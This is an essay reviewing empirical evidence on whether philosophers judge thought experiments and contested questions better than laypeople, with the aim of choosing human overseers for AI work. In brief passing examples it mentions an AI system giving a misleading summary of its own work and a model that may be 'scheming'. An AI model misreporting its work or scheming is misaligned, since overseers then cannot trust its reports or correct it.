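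There is a little direct evidence on how far the analogy holds. Kilov and Hendy found in 2022 that philosophers were as prone to certain illusions about what is possible as other academics, except mathematicians, who were less prone. The analogy compares philosophers to mathematicians, among other professions, so philosophers were supposed to share this advantage.

Physicists outperform laypeople at thought experiments in physics by less than one might expect. Samuel Schindler and Pierre Saint-Germier gave both groups six such thought experiments with known correct answers. Fischer, Engelhardt and Herbelot (2022), in *Philosophers’ linguistic expertise*, report that a clear majority of both groups got five of the six right. The physicists did better on half of the cases, but these were not the ones that required more knowledge of physics. If training in physics gives only a modest advantage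 at thought experiments in physics, premise 1 supports less than the defence needs, at least for this kind of task.

### How different are philosophers' verdicts?

Horvath distinguishes two things that defenders might mean by expertise in judging cases. On the master model, philosophers' verdicts are far better than other people's across their whole field. On the immunity model, philosophers have much the same understanding of knowledge or wrongness as everyone else, but irrelevant factors distort their verdicts less.

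Mastery can be measured in chess. A player rated 2400, about the level of an international master, beats a club player rated 1800 in about 97 per cent of games and loses fewer than 1 per cent. Nobody can score philosophers like this, so Horvath proposes a minimal test. If philosophers are masters, their verdicts should at least be very different from laypeople's.

In most studies, philosophers' judgements about cases do not differ significantly from laypeople's. Edouard Machery tested one of Saul Kripke's cases, in which the mathematician Gödel stole his proof from an unknown man called Schmidt. Kripke thought that the name "Gödel" would still refer to the thief. Among philosophers of language, 83.9 per cent agreed, compared with 76.9 per cent of laypeople, and the difference was not significant. Language experts did differ significantly among themselves, with sociolinguists and historical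 linguists more inclined to say that the name refers to Schmidt. Since specialists in neighbouring fields lean in different directions on the same question, their training cannot be bringing all of them closer to the truth.

Horvath's test is a little unfair, however, because a large difference is impossible when most laypeople are already right. If Kripke's answer is correct, even a group of perfect judges would beat the laypeople in Machery's study by only 23 points. Gettier cases such as the stopped clock have the same problem, since clear majorities of laypeople in many countries agree with philosophers that these are not cases of knowledge. But these results also suggest that people don't need philosophical training to judge such cases.

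A 2016 experiment by Horvath and Alex Wiegmann gives a more mixed picture. They asked expert epistemologists and laypeople whether characters in short stories had knowledge. The two groups' average answers were always on the same side of the scale, which Horvath counts as evidence against mastery. But the groups differed widely on one story, in which a little girl has a belief about how a coin flip will come out. Only 3.8 per cent of the experts agreed that she knew the outcome, compared with 33.8 per cent of the laypeople. In a follow-up with 178 laypeople and six versions of the story, 36 per cent agreed overall.

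Presumably no one can know the outcome of a fair coin flip in advance, so this is about as close as such studies get to having a known correct answer, and the experts did much better than the laypeople. Some of the laypeople may have used "knew" loosely, to mean that the girl felt sure. Even so, an expert who avoids the loose use has an advantage in a discussion where the strict meaning matters.

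The same experiment included stories modelled on a well-known case in which a man drives through an area full of fake barns and happens to look at the only real one. He correctly believes that it is a barn, but textbooks usually teach that he does not know this, because he could easily have been wrong. On average, the expert epistemologists, like the laypeople, leaned towards saying that people in such situations do have knowledge, though the experts' answers were rather polarised. Researchers sometimes use the textbook consensus as a substitute for an answer key, and this result shows that doing so is risky, because the consensus on fake barns does not match the specialists' verdicts.

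The evidence therefore counts heavily against general mastery, although philosophers may still avoid some gross errors. If mastery existed, a company could find a few eminent philosophers and defer to their verdicts. Philosophers themselves don't defer in this way. Horvath observes that students and less eminent colleagues wouldn't give up their view of the fake-barn case just because a leading epistemologist disagreed, whereas an amateur chess player would usually reconsider a move on hearing that it felt wrong to a grandmaster.

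In *Survey*, a notice dated 30 July 2026, Bauer (2026) invites philosophers to take Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe's new five-minute study of thought experiments. Participants see at the end how philosophers and non-philosophers answered each question, but the notice gives no results. Like the earlier comparisons, the study could show where the groups differ without showing which is right.

### What students learn

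When philosophers and laypeople do differ, training is only one possible explanation. People with unusual verdicts may be more likely to choose philosophy, and students who disagree with the standard answers may be more likely to leave. To separate these explanations, researchers at the University of Warsaw followed two cohorts of students from their first semester until after the end of their degree. The 226 participants were studying philosophy or cognitive science and answered the same questions about ten famous cases up to seven times. The researchers combined each answer with the student's confidence in it to give a score from −5 (a confident no) to +5 (a confident yes).

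The philosophy students' answers to two of the cases changed a lot in the first semester, when they took epistemology and discussed both cases in detail. Most of them had already denied that the person in the Gettier case had knowledge, but their average score fell by a further 1.6 points. In the fake barn case, they went from leaning towards saying the person had knowledge to leaning against it. The cognitive science students' answers barely changed on either case.

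The teaching did not seem to carry over to cases that the students had not discussed. In one of these, another case about knowledge called Truetemp, a device in a man's head gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, but he has no idea why he has them. The philosophy students' verdicts on this case changed much less, and the change was not clearly towards the textbook answer.

Self-selection explained some of the differences, since the philosophy students already differed considerably from the others on two cases at the start, including the fake-barn case. The researchers found no sign that dropout mattered, because students who had left by the third round had initially given much the same answers as those who stayed.

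The researchers think the simplest explanation of these results is that students adopt the standard verdict on each case they are taught. Learning a general method for judging cases should have changed their verdicts on all the cases, and acquiring a skill specific to epistemology or ethics should have changed the verdicts within that field together, but neither happened.

This is plausible, but the study cannot rule out a better kind of learning. A student who is persuaded that lucky guesses are not knowledge has a good reason to change her mind about the Gettier case. That reason may not help much with Truetemp, where the man's beliefs are reliable but he cannot justify them. The cognitive science students are also an imperfect comparison group because they took a fair amount of philosophy, and some skills might develop only after the first degree.

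The fake-barn results are the most awkward for the defence. In Warsaw, a semester of epistemology moved students towards the textbook verdict, which the expert epistemologists in the 2016 study on average rejected. We would expect this if students mainly get feedback on whether they agree with their teachers. A philosophy degree may therefore give an appointing manager reason to think that a candidate knows the standard answers to standard cases. It gives much less reason to expect good verdicts on a new kind of case, such as whether an AI system's misleading summary of its own work was a lie.

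### Immune or informed?

Williamson's modest claim fits the immunity model better than the master model, but the immunity model has also done badly. Horvath's standard is that philosophers must be substantially more resistant to irrelevant factors than laypeople in a wide range of cases, and the experiments on order and framing fall far short of showing this. The model has had some partial successes. Guido Löhr asked people about several versions of Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user a lifetime of pleasant but unreal experiences. Philosophers answered somewhat more consistently than laypeople, though 29 per cent of them contradicted themselves.

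But bias does not prove a lack of skill. Buckwalter's *Intuition Fail* considers the experiments on philosophers alongside research on other fields, where genuine experts also have biases and limitations. In one study, the order of chess problems affected masters, who are still far better than ordinary players. Grandmasters showed no such effect, and Horvath suggests that immunity to bias may be a by-product of very high mastery. If so, philosophers are unlikely to have this immunity without that level of mastery. This is a lot to infer from one study of chess players, but Horvath is right that there are no clear examples of people who acquired the immunity alone.

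Schindler and Saint-Germier therefore propose a different version of the defence. They accept that philosophers may be no less prone to bias than anyone else, but argue that philosophers better understand the question in a thought experiment and which details matter. Philosophers' verdicts could then be preferable even if bias affected everyone equally.

Invented figures show how this could work. Suppose that framing and similar biases lead 10 per cent of people who understand a case to the wrong verdict, among philosophers and laypeople alike. Suppose also that 15 per cent of laypeople and 5 per cent of philosophers misunderstand the case and so are right only half the time. The laypeople's error rate is then 16 per cent (0.85 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.50), and the philosophers' is 12 per cent (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.50). An experiment on framing would find no difference between the groups, even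 though the philosophers reach the right verdict more often.

Schindler and Saint-Germier tested this version on 484 philosophers and non-philosophers, using cases adapted from well-known thought experiments in theoretical philosophy. They asked for verdicts and tested skills such as judging whether a described situation is possible and which of its features are relevant. Philosophers did better on these skills, but the effect was small. The philosophers' verdicts differed significantly from the non-philosophers' in three of the six cases.

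The informed-expert version of the defence is the most credible general one, because it predicts a small advantage and the researchers found one. But it is of limited use for choosing judges. If laypeople go wrong because they miss the point of a case, a clearer description may help them as much as a philosophy degree would. John Turri found in 2013 that laypeople came closer to the textbook verdict on a Gettier case when the story made the relevant information easier to notice. A company might gain more by giving its overseers a careful briefing than by hiring philosophers to work from a vague one.

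### Better with words, but no more stable

Philosophers might also get their advantage from skill with language. When people read a word, they automatically draw the usual inferences from it, and a good reader suppresses the ones that the context excludes. Thought experiments require a lot of this skill because they often separate things that normally go together. In the philosophy of mind, for example, a "zombie" is a being that is physically just like a human but has no conscious experience, so readers have to suppress the inference that it has rotting flesh. In one study, twice as many laypeople accepted that such beings lacked experience when the text called them "zombies" as when it called them "duplicates".

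Fischer and colleagues tested this skill in 94 academic philosophers and 92 psychology undergraduates. They used short sentences so that familiarity with thought experiments would not matter. The verb "see" normally suggests that an object is in front of the viewer. In "Jack sees the problems that lie behind him", it should mean only that Jack knows what problems he had in the past, so the reader has to suppress the spatial suggestion. Participants rated the plausibility of such sentences from 1 to 5. Other versions used "is aware of", which is less strongly associated with sight, and some sentences were about visible objects.

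The philosophers did show more skill in one respect. They found it more plausible than the undergraduates did that someone could be aware of a visible object behind him, such as a spot on a wall. This suggests they were better at dropping the idea that he must be looking at it. They also seemed slightly better with "is aware of" in sentences about past problems, but that difference was not significant.

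With "see", the advantage disappeared. In an earlier study, undergraduates gave an average rating of 4.03 to sentences that said outright that someone knew what his problems had been. Readers who understood the "see" sentences in the same way should have rated them about as highly. Instead, all the groups gave ratings close to the neutral midpoint of 3, and philosophers' ratings were no nearer to 4 than undergraduates'.

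Fischer and colleagues conclude that philosophers are probably better at using concepts, but that this skill does not protect them even from the bias it should help with most. The result does not transfer straightforwardly to philosophical cases, because a careful reader might mark down a sentence like "Jack sees the problems that lie behind him" just for being awkward. But the experiment does show that we can't safely infer stable verdicts from a relevant skill, so anyone choosing judges would have to test the judges' verdicts directly.

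Fischer and colleagues also suggest the easier remedy of avoiding words with strong misleading associations when writing the cases. This would help both philosophers and laypeople. Similarly, an overseer deciding whether a model was "scheming" could start from a description of the model's actions that doesn't use the word.

### Particular skills for particular questions

Egler and Ross think that philosophical skills are specific, so they object that both sides have asked too general a question. On their version of the defence, a particular skill may protect some philosophers from particular mistakes, and they argue that the evidence already supports at least one such case.

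People become less willing to say that someone knows something after hearing of a way he could be wrong, even if he has never thought of it. The philosopher Jennifer Nagel attributes this to epistemic egocentrism, a tendency to judge others as if they shared our information. On her account, we have the possible error in mind, so we fault him for ignoring it.

Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman reported a pattern of this kind in 2020, finding that sceptical pressure affected philosophers' judgments about knowledge less than those of laypeople or other academics. On Nagel's account this is an advantage. However, some epistemologists hold that the standards for knowledge rise when someone raises a possibility of error, and on their view the pressure may have affected the philosophers too little. Whether the result counts as expertise depends on whether the standards do rise, which epistemologists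 are still debating.

The moral framing experiment by Horvath and Wiegmann also fits a piecemeal view, since ethicists seemed less biased than laypeople in only some scenarios. But it is hard to predict where philosophers will do better. When researchers test many cases and biases, philosophers will do better on a few by chance, so each apparent advantage needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

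The evidence does not rule out the piecemeal defence, but this is the least convenient version for someone choosing judges. "Philosopher" would be too broad a category to select from, and even "epistemologist" might be. They would need to know which skill a question requires and then test candidates for it. Researchers have at least begun to develop such tests for questions about fake-barn and trolley cases.

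### Argument instead of intuition

Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch think the debate rests on a mistake about what philosophers do. According to their mischaracterisation objection, philosophers support their verdicts on cases with arguments rather than using intuitions as evidence. If this is true, it matters much less whether philosophers have better intuitions than other people, so the expertise defence is unnecessary.

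Cappelen and Deutsch support this by examining what the inventors of famous thought experiments wrote. In one of Gettier's cases, Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Gettier says that Smith does not know that his conclusion is true. Horvath, who defends the objection, points out that Gettier never appeals to the reader's intuition, and that he stresses that Brown is there "by the sheerest coincidence". On this reading, the coincidence is Gettier's reason for his verdict.

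It could also explain a verdict that he expected readers to share anyway. A few philosophers, including Frances Kamm, openly rely on intuitions about cases, but nobody has surveyed the literature systematically enough to say how common this is. Horvath accepts that the truth is probably somewhere in between.

Other critics object that arguments need premises, and that these may rest on intuition too, such as the premise that a coincidence prevents Smith from knowing. Horvath replies that such premises are usually general principles, which experimental philosophers have hardly tested. That weakens the existing experiments as criticism of philosophy, but it doesn't show that philosophers' judgments about principles are any better. In the most striking test of such judgments so far, a 2012 study found that the order of cases changed philosophers' endorsement of the doctrine of double effect,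 but the finding failed to replicate.

Arguments do seem to affect people's verdicts, although one study raised doubts about this. Tomasz Wysocki reported in 2017 that arguments for and against knowledge made no significant difference to people's verdicts on a stopped-clock case. If this were generally true, philosophers' arguments might be little more than rationalisations. But Wysocki's argument for knowledge was weak, appealing only to the belief's practical usefulness. Horvath and Wiegmann replicated his result and then added a better argument, which made a clear difference. In a second experiment, they put the arguments into a conversation between friends and used two further cases, and the arguments again influenced people's verdicts.

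Intuition and argument may be hard to separate. *Forming Impressions*, a work on expertise in perception and intuition, describes much of philosophy as people talking each other into what they consider better intuitions, which requires no recognised expert. Something like this may have happened to the Warsaw students in their epistemology classes. But people can also talk each other into worse intuitions, and Horvath and Wiegmann's experiments measured only whether arguments persuade people, which bad arguments can do too.

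Horvath thinks that expertise in judging cases is largely a myth, but that analysing arguments is one of the most plausible skills for philosophers to claim. The experiments threaten this kind of expertise least, mainly because they were not designed to test it. It also suits oversight better than the other kinds. If an overseer explains what is wrong with a premise, her colleagues can check the explanation, whereas if she rejects an argument because a premise seems wrong to her, they can only decide whether to trust her. But people who can produce reasons can't necessarily tell good ones from bad, and a company would have to test how well candidates rate arguments to find those who can.

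## What does disagreement among philosophers show about their reliability?

Philosophers still disagree on most of the big questions, though if they are good at analysing arguments, we might expect the arguments to lead them to the same conclusions. The best evidence of this disagreement comes from two surveys that the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing.

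In late 2009 they sent 30 questions to 1,972 philosophers at 99 leading departments, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 931 (47 per cent) completed the survey. In late 2020 they approached 7,685 philosophers, including the regular staff of most philosophy departments in six English-speaking countries and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of these, 1,785 (23 per cent) took part. The new survey had 100 questions. Everyone got the same 40 and a random ten of the other 60, and 925 people went on to answer all 100.

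Respondents could "accept" or "lean toward" a listed answer, and the published results usually combine the two. They could also endorse several answers, write in their own, say they were undecided, or object that the question was unclear or had no correct answer. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology replied more often than others, and women less often, but correcting for both changed few results by more than three points. About 80 per cent of respondents placed themselves in the analytic tradition, so the survey provides little evidence about other traditions.

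The table gives some of the 2020 percentages from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. The percentages exclude people who skipped a question or did not know the issue well enough. Anyone else who did not endorse exactly one listed answer counts as "other".

| Question | Most popular answer | Remaining listed answers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world that we can know about? | Yes: 78.2 | Idealism: 5.4; scepticism: 4.8 | 11.6 |
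| Does God exist? | No: 66.7 | Yes: 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Should the bystander switch the trolley? | Yes: 62.5 | No: 12.6 | 24.9 |
| Metaethics: are there objective moral facts? | Yes (moral realism): 61.6 | No: 25.8 | 12.7 |
| Do abstract objects such as numbers exist? | No: 41.4 | Yes: 37.8 | 20.8 |
| Newcomb's problem: one box or two? | Two: 38.5 | One: 30.7 | 30.8 |
| What is consciousness? | Functionalism: 29.5 | Dualism: 20.0; identity theory: 11.5; panpsychism: 6.1; eliminativism: 3.8 | 29.1 |
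| Normative ethics: which theory is right? | Virtue ethics: 25.0 | Consequentialism: 21.4; deontology: 19.7 | 33.8 |

Functionalists think a state is conscious because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of, while dualists think consciousness is nonphysical. In normative ethics, virtue ethics puts character first, consequentialism puts outcomes first, and deontology puts duties first.

In Newcomb's problem, a player chooses between taking a closed box and taking both that box and an open one containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. Causal decision theorists take both boxes because the choice cannot change what is already inside. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box because people who do so almost always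 get the million dollars. The problem is less widely known than its fame among decision theorists suggests, since 714 of the 1,785 respondents skipped it or were unfamiliar with it.

The trolley answers also show the order effect that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in philosophers, in a sample that other researchers collected. Among respondents who chose a listed answer, 89 per cent of those who saw the switch question first would switch, compared with 78 per cent of those who had already considered pushing the man. Nine other pairs of related questions showed no order effect that survived correction for multiple comparisons. Trolley cases therefore seem unusually susceptible to order effects, and question order probably explains little of the disagreement in the table.

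### Eleven years later

If philosophers were converging on answers, the leading answers should have gained support between the surveys. The organisers compared responses from similar departments in both years. The largest swing was 7.5 points away from invariantism, the view that the standards for saying someone "knows" something do not vary with context. Non-classical logic gained 6.7 points. Among people who answered both surveys, most swings were under two points.

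The organisers took this as support for the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds, but net swings cannot establish that, because people who move in opposite directions cancel out. The figures do show little convergence. When "other" answers are excluded, the leading answer's share rose on about half of the repeated questions and fell on about half, and the average change was less than one point. But eleven years is a short time in philosophy, and a slow trend could be hard to see.

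Philosophers were also poor at predicting what their colleagues think. In *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2013), Bourget and Chalmers report asking philosophers to predict the results of the first survey. The 216 members of the target group who did so were off by about 15 percentage points on average, excluding "other" answers. They expected an even split on whether some sentences are true purely because of their meaning, as "all bachelors are unmarried" seems to be, but 71 per cent thought that some are. They expected 67 per cent support for scientific realism, roughly the view that science describes the world as it really is, but the actual figure was 87 per cent.

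On most questions, philosophers underestimated how many of their colleagues held the leading view, so the profession is less divided than its members believe. A survey is therefore a better way for an outsider to learn what most philosophers think than asking one of them.

### A ceiling on accuracy

Disagreement limits how many philosophers can be right, even if nobody knows the answer. Suppose that a question has several possible answers, exactly one of which is true, and that shares s₁, s₂, …, sₖ of the respondents give them. If answer j is the true one, the share of respondents who are right is sⱼ. Whichever answer is true, this share cannot be larger than the largest of the shares:

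share who are right ≤ max(s₁, s₂, …, sₖ)

At most 38.5 per cent of respondents can be right about Newcomb's problem. That is the share who would take both boxes, and if they are right, the 30.7 per cent who would take one box are wrong. In normative ethics, at most 25.0 per cent can be right and at least 41.1 per cent must be wrong, because even if the most popular theory is true, the supporters of the other two are mistaken.

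Some respondents who answered "other" were undecided, which is not a mistake, so it may be fairer to count only those who chose a listed answer. The ceilings then rise to 55.6 per cent for Newcomb's problem and 37.8 per cent for normative ethics. The true answer might also be missing from the list. A pluralist, for example, may think that duties and outcomes both matter and that neither is more basic. If some such view is correct, up to 33.8 per cent of all respondents could be right about normative ethics, because that is the share who answered "other". Allowing for an unlisted answer does not raise the ceiling for Newcomb's problem, where fewer respondents chose "other" than chose the leading answer.

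The ceiling does not apply if a question is ill-posed. Two people who understand "empiricism" differently can give opposite answers and both be right, and if there is no fact of the matter, neither answer is right or wrong. Bourget and Chalmers used short labels for the answers and admit that many of them are ambiguous. In 2009, almost 10 per cent of respondents called the choice between empiricism and rationalism too unclear to answer. Only 2 per cent said this about Newcomb's problem, so its low ceiling is harder to dismiss.

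Even if the most popular listed answer to each of the 30 questions in the 2009 survey was correct, the average respondent answered only about 48 per cent of the questions correctly. With "other" answers removed, the figure is about 65 per cent. Picking listed answers at random would score about 45 per cent, because most questions had only two. A maximum of 65 per cent is not impressive, and the real figure is lower if the most popular answer to any question is wrong.

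However, disagreement only limits how reliable philosophers can be on average. Suppose that a tenth of philosophers always answer yes-or-no questions correctly and the rest do no better than chance. About 55 per cent will be right on each question (10 per cent plus half of the remaining 90). A survey would show the same 55–45 split if every philosopher had a 55 per cent chance of being right, so the results cannot rule out a reliable minority. They do limit its size. Philosophers who were right about everything would all give the same answers, so given the split on normative ethics, they could make up no more than about a third of the profession. Identifying them without already knowing the right answers is a separate problem.

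### Do specialists agree more?

Specialists are the obvious candidates for a reliable minority. If years of work on a question help people find the answer, specialists should agree with each other more than other philosophers do, at least when there is enough evidence to settle the question.

Specialists sometimes agree with one another more than other philosophers do. In a 2020 survey, leaving out "other" answers, 77 per cent of decision theorists would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, compared with 54 per cent of other philosophers. Metaphysicians were also more united than non-specialists about abstract objects: 64 per cent of metaphysicians believed in them, while 57 per cent of non-specialists did not.

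In other fields specialists were more divided. Seventy-three per cent of non-specialists supported classical logic, but only 54 per cent of logicians did. Contextualism, the view that the standards for "knowing" vary with context, had the support of 71 per cent of non-specialists and 50 per cent of epistemologists. Some of this division may reflect specialists' better understanding of the difficulties. In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers found that specialists rejected the choice they were offered 15.4 per cent of the time, compared with 12.2 per cent for non-specialists, and 39 per cent of epistemologists rejected the choice between empiricism and rationalism. A specialist who sees that a question conflates two issues may be the better judge, even though she looks less decided in a survey.

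The gap between specialists and other philosophers is by far the widest in the philosophy of religion. In 2020, 78 per cent of philosophers of religion believed in God, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers. Agreement among specialists can therefore be a reliable sign of truth only if most philosophers are wrong about God.

Self-selection is the natural explanation. A religious philosopher has a reason to specialise in religion, and an atheist may not want to spend a career on a being she thinks does not exist. If nobody changed their mind, theists' odds of specialising in the philosophy of religion would have to be about 17 times those of atheists to produce these figures, which is high but not absurd for a field so closely tied to personal faith. Studying the arguments may also have converted some people. The surveys cannot show how much each effect contributed, because they did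 not record what people believed before they chose a field.

Self-selection is a weaker explanation for decision theory. Few people can have strong feelings about Newcomb's problem before they study it, and it seems unlikely that two-boxers are drawn to the subject by their view of it. If nobody changed their mind, two-boxers' odds of specialising would need to be about three times those of one-boxers to explain the difference. Training probably accounts for more of the difference here, but if students mostly adopt the verdicts they are taught, as the Warsaw study suggested, training can spread mistakes as well as correct them.

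The sample is also small. With "other" answers included, the post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73 per cent of the 48 decision theorists who answered would take both boxes and 21 per cent would take one. Sampling error alone could put the first figure anywhere from about 60 to 86 per cent. The post calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" and ranks other fields by how far they lean towards taking one box. Taking one box may be the correct answer, but it is circular to identify experts by whether they agree with one's own view.

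It is not always clear who the relevant specialists are, either. The same post breaks down, by specialty, the answers about consciousness from philosophers at departments comparable to those in the 2009 survey. Among philosophers of mind, 60 per cent were physicalists, who think the mind is entirely physical, and 26 per cent were non-physicalists. Among philosophers of cognitive science, the figures were 78 and 12 per cent. Sixty-two per cent of philosophers of mind said there is a "hard problem" of explaining why physical processes come with experience at all, compared with 48 per cent of philosophers of cognitive science.

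When a company decides which kind of specialist to appoint as overseers, it can therefore also be deciding which answer they will give. If the disputed work is about which decision theory an AI system should follow, a panel of decision theorists will probably favour causal decision theory before reading the work. This may be a reason to include both sides on the panel, but not a reason to avoid specialists, who are still the most likely to know the arguments.

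### The argument from disagreement

Several philosophers have concluded from this kind of disagreement that philosophy is unreliable. Jason Brennan compares its students to passengers who want to go to São Paulo and board planes from Dallas without knowing where each plane is going. A few arrive, but most land somewhere else. The passengers at least find out where they have landed, whereas philosophers do not. As Seipel sets it out in *Philosophy, Famine Relief, and the Sceptical Challenge from Disagreement*, Brennan's argument is roughly this:

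1. Someone with no view on a philosophical question should use philosophical methods to answer it only if they are more likely than not to lead to the truth.
2. Philosophers who are equally careful, unbiased and well informed disagree widely about the answers.
3. An outsider has no way of telling which of them are right, and no reason to expect to do better than they did.
4. The more they disagree, the less likely it is that their methods will lead the outsider to the truth.
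5. Therefore, on most philosophical questions, the outsider should remain agnostic.

If ten theories of the mind have equally many supporters and only one is true, an outsider who takes up philosophy has about a 10 per cent chance of ending up with the true one. The 2009 survey found less extreme disagreement. Across its 30 questions, the average ceiling on the share of philosophers who could be right is just below Brennan's 50 per cent threshold if "other" answers count as failures, and well above it if they don't. Premise 2 therefore leads to the conclusion less directly than the example suggests.

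Premise 3 matters most here. Brennan allows that individual philosophers may be justified in their views, but his argument is about an outsider who cannot tell which ones are. A manager choosing overseers is in the same position. If the manager could recognise better judges, disagreement across the profession would matter much less.

Hilary Kornblith begins *Belief in the Face of Controversy* by noting how widespread disagreement is in politics, religion and history. According to Seminar's *Persistent disagreement*, he, Richard Feldman and David Christensen hold that disagreement with a peer undermines one's grounds for belief. If someone with the same evidence, training and ability reaches the opposite conclusion, that is evidence of a mistake in one's own reasoning. Philosophers constantly face such disagreement, so Kornblith recommends that they suspend judgment. Thomas Kelly and Richard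 Foley reply that it can be reasonable to keep one's view.

Most philosophers would probably side with Kelly and Foley, since 70 per cent of those who answered a related question in 2020 thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. But this doesn't show that philosophers are reliable, because two people who contradict each other can't both be right, even if both are rational. A company that has to decide whether a model is safe needs the person who is right.

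Some philosophers accept much of the sceptical argument and propose a different aim for philosophy. In *Philosophical Scepticism and the Aims of Philosophy*, Beebee (2018) argues that philosophers do not and cannot know many of the claims they make, and that philosophy should stop aiming at knowledge. Barnett suggests in *Philosophy Without Belief* that philosophers should reach their views by "insulated" reasoning, which sets aside the fact that others disagree. They could then defend a view sincerely without believing it all things considered.

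Beebee's proposal is little use to an overseer, who needs to know whether an argument for safety is sound. Barnett's is more useful. If the members of a panel all adjusted their views to match the others', their agreement would be weak evidence, so it makes sense to first ask each member what the arguments alone support.

Chalmers defends a more limited claim than Brennan's, that there has been no large collective convergence to the truth on the big questions of philosophy. If most philosophers had converged on the truth, they would agree with one another, and on most of these questions they don't. He calls this a "glass-half-empty" thesis because it allows for other kinds of progress. It also allows that some individuals may have found the truth, since it only denies collective convergence. Peter van Inwagen contrasts philosophy with physics, where researchers disagree at the frontier but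 share a large body of settled theory, whereas almost nothing in philosophy is settled.

Agreement would not prove that philosophers had found the truth either. Philosophy Now's *The P Word* points out that Chalmers thinks physicalism is probably wrong, although it has the most support. Philosophers read the same papers and learn from one another, so a majority may consist largely of people who have made the same mistake. An outsider therefore can't avoid Brennan's problem simply by adopting the majority view.

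### What the surveys leave out

The most common reply is that the survey questions were not representative of philosophy. Bourget and Chalmers chose widely discussed topics that would work as multiple-choice questions, and philosophers seldom discuss what they have already settled. A survey that asked physicists only about the interpretation of quantum mechanics would make them look unreliable too. This is a fair objection to using the average ceiling as a measure of philosophy as a whole. But much of the disagreement is about basic matters such as what makes an act right. Parts of alignment research are also likely to be contested, so a company would want to know how well philosophers do on contested questions.

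Another reply is that philosophers agree about which views have failed. The surveys provide some evidence of this. None of the four theories of perception in the 2020 survey had majority support, but fewer than 4 per cent of respondents settled on the sense-datum theory, according to which we directly perceive mental items rather than the objects around us. Ruling out one theory is progress even if nobody knows which of the other three is true.

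Despite Gettier's famous counterexamples, 24 per cent of the philosophers who answered the question in the PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned towards the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Some may have meant a demanding kind of justification, which a man who happens to read the right time from a stopped clock would lack. Even so, the consensus against this view is weaker than textbooks suggest.

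The blog post *unreliable philosophy* (2012), a reply to Brennan, questions whether philosophy in general is the right reference class for judging reliability, and whether there is any better alternative to doing philosophy as well as we can. The first point is correct in principle, since a minority of philosophers might be reliable, but somebody still has to identify them. The second applies directly to overseers. Brennan's outsider can remain agnostic about free will indefinitely, but a company has to release a model or hold it back, and either choice relies on somebody's judgment.

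Seipel argues instead that philosophers often share too few premises for arguments to resolve their disagreements. Singer, for example, argues that most of us should give far more to famine relief. He compares distant poverty with a drowning child and relies on the principle that we must prevent very bad things when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Nearly everyone agrees that we must save the child, but many critics reject the principle because it would condemn ordinary spending on luxuries. Both sides can reason well and still disagree. Seipel concludes that sceptics must show, case by case, that philosophers shared enough premises to settle the question.

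This is a good defence of philosophers' reasoning but not of their conclusions. If two camps start from incompatible premises, at least one has a false premise, and careful reasoning may not reveal which. The surveys recorded only people's final answers, not whether Singer's critics think his conclusion follows from his principle, or which objection to the principle his supporters find most serious. Philosophers who disagree about famine relief might give very similar answers to those questions, and researchers can test this by having them rate the arguments.

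## Which markers of good philosophical judgment have been proposed, and do they predict anything?

A manager who can't judge philosophical arguments can still check whether a candidate has a doctorate, a high score on a reasoning test or a good forecasting record. These are examples of markers, which are observable traits, credentials or test scores that people propose as signs of good judgment. A marker is useful only if it has some validity, meaning that it correlates with the quality of a person's judgment.

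Suppose the manager has two candidates and picks the one who scores higher on the marker. If r is the marker's validity, and marker scores and judgment together follow a normal distribution, the chance of picking the better judge is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The chance is 50 per cent when r is 0, 60 per cent when r is 0.3 and 75 per cent when r is 0.7.

To calculate r, researchers need an independent measure of judgment, which they don't have for philosophical questions. Instead, they have compared markers with things they can measure, such as scores on logic tests, the positions philosophers hold and the accuracy of forecasts about world events.

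### Degrees and training

A doctorate or an academic post in philosophy mainly shows that other philosophers thought well of someone's work. The experiments on order and framing give little reason to think that people with these credentials judge cases more consistently than other people do. But there is now fairly good evidence that philosophical training improves general reasoning.

*Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (Prinzing and Vazquez, 2025) analysed surveys of 649,511 American undergraduates at 804 colleges and universities, including 4,843 philosophy majors. Students reported their scores on the SAT, a college admissions test, when they arrived. Some cohorts also reported their later scores on the GRE and the LSAT, admissions tests for graduate school and law school. More recent cohorts rated their own curiosity, rigour and open-mindedness at the start and end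 of their degrees.

The early scores matter because philosophy attracts people who already reason well. An earlier review by the same two researchers, *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, found that philosophers were on average more logical, reflective and open-minded than other people, but found no good evidence that studying philosophy was the cause. The larger dataset confirmed that self-selection is part of the explanation. Each additional standard deviation in verbal SAT score raised a student's odds of majoring in philosophy by 57 per cent.

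After adjusting for SAT scores, Prinzing and Vazquez found that philosophy majors averaged 573 on the verbal GRE, compared with 540 for other students (d = 0.48), and 157 on the LSAT, compared with 155 (d = 0.35). Philosophy ranked first among 57 majors on both tests. It ranked 30th on the quantitative GRE, which suggests the advantage is specific to language and logic. After adjustment for freshman self-ratings, philosophy majors also rated their own intellectual habits slightly higher than other students did.

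The LSAT gap means a philosophy major would outscore another student with the same SAT results about 60 per cent of the time. Even this may overstate the effect of training. As Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge, the SAT has no section on logical reasoning, so the students who chose philosophy may already have been better at logic in a way the adjustment missed. SAT scores are also an imperfect measure of ability, so adjusting for them removes only part of any initial difference.

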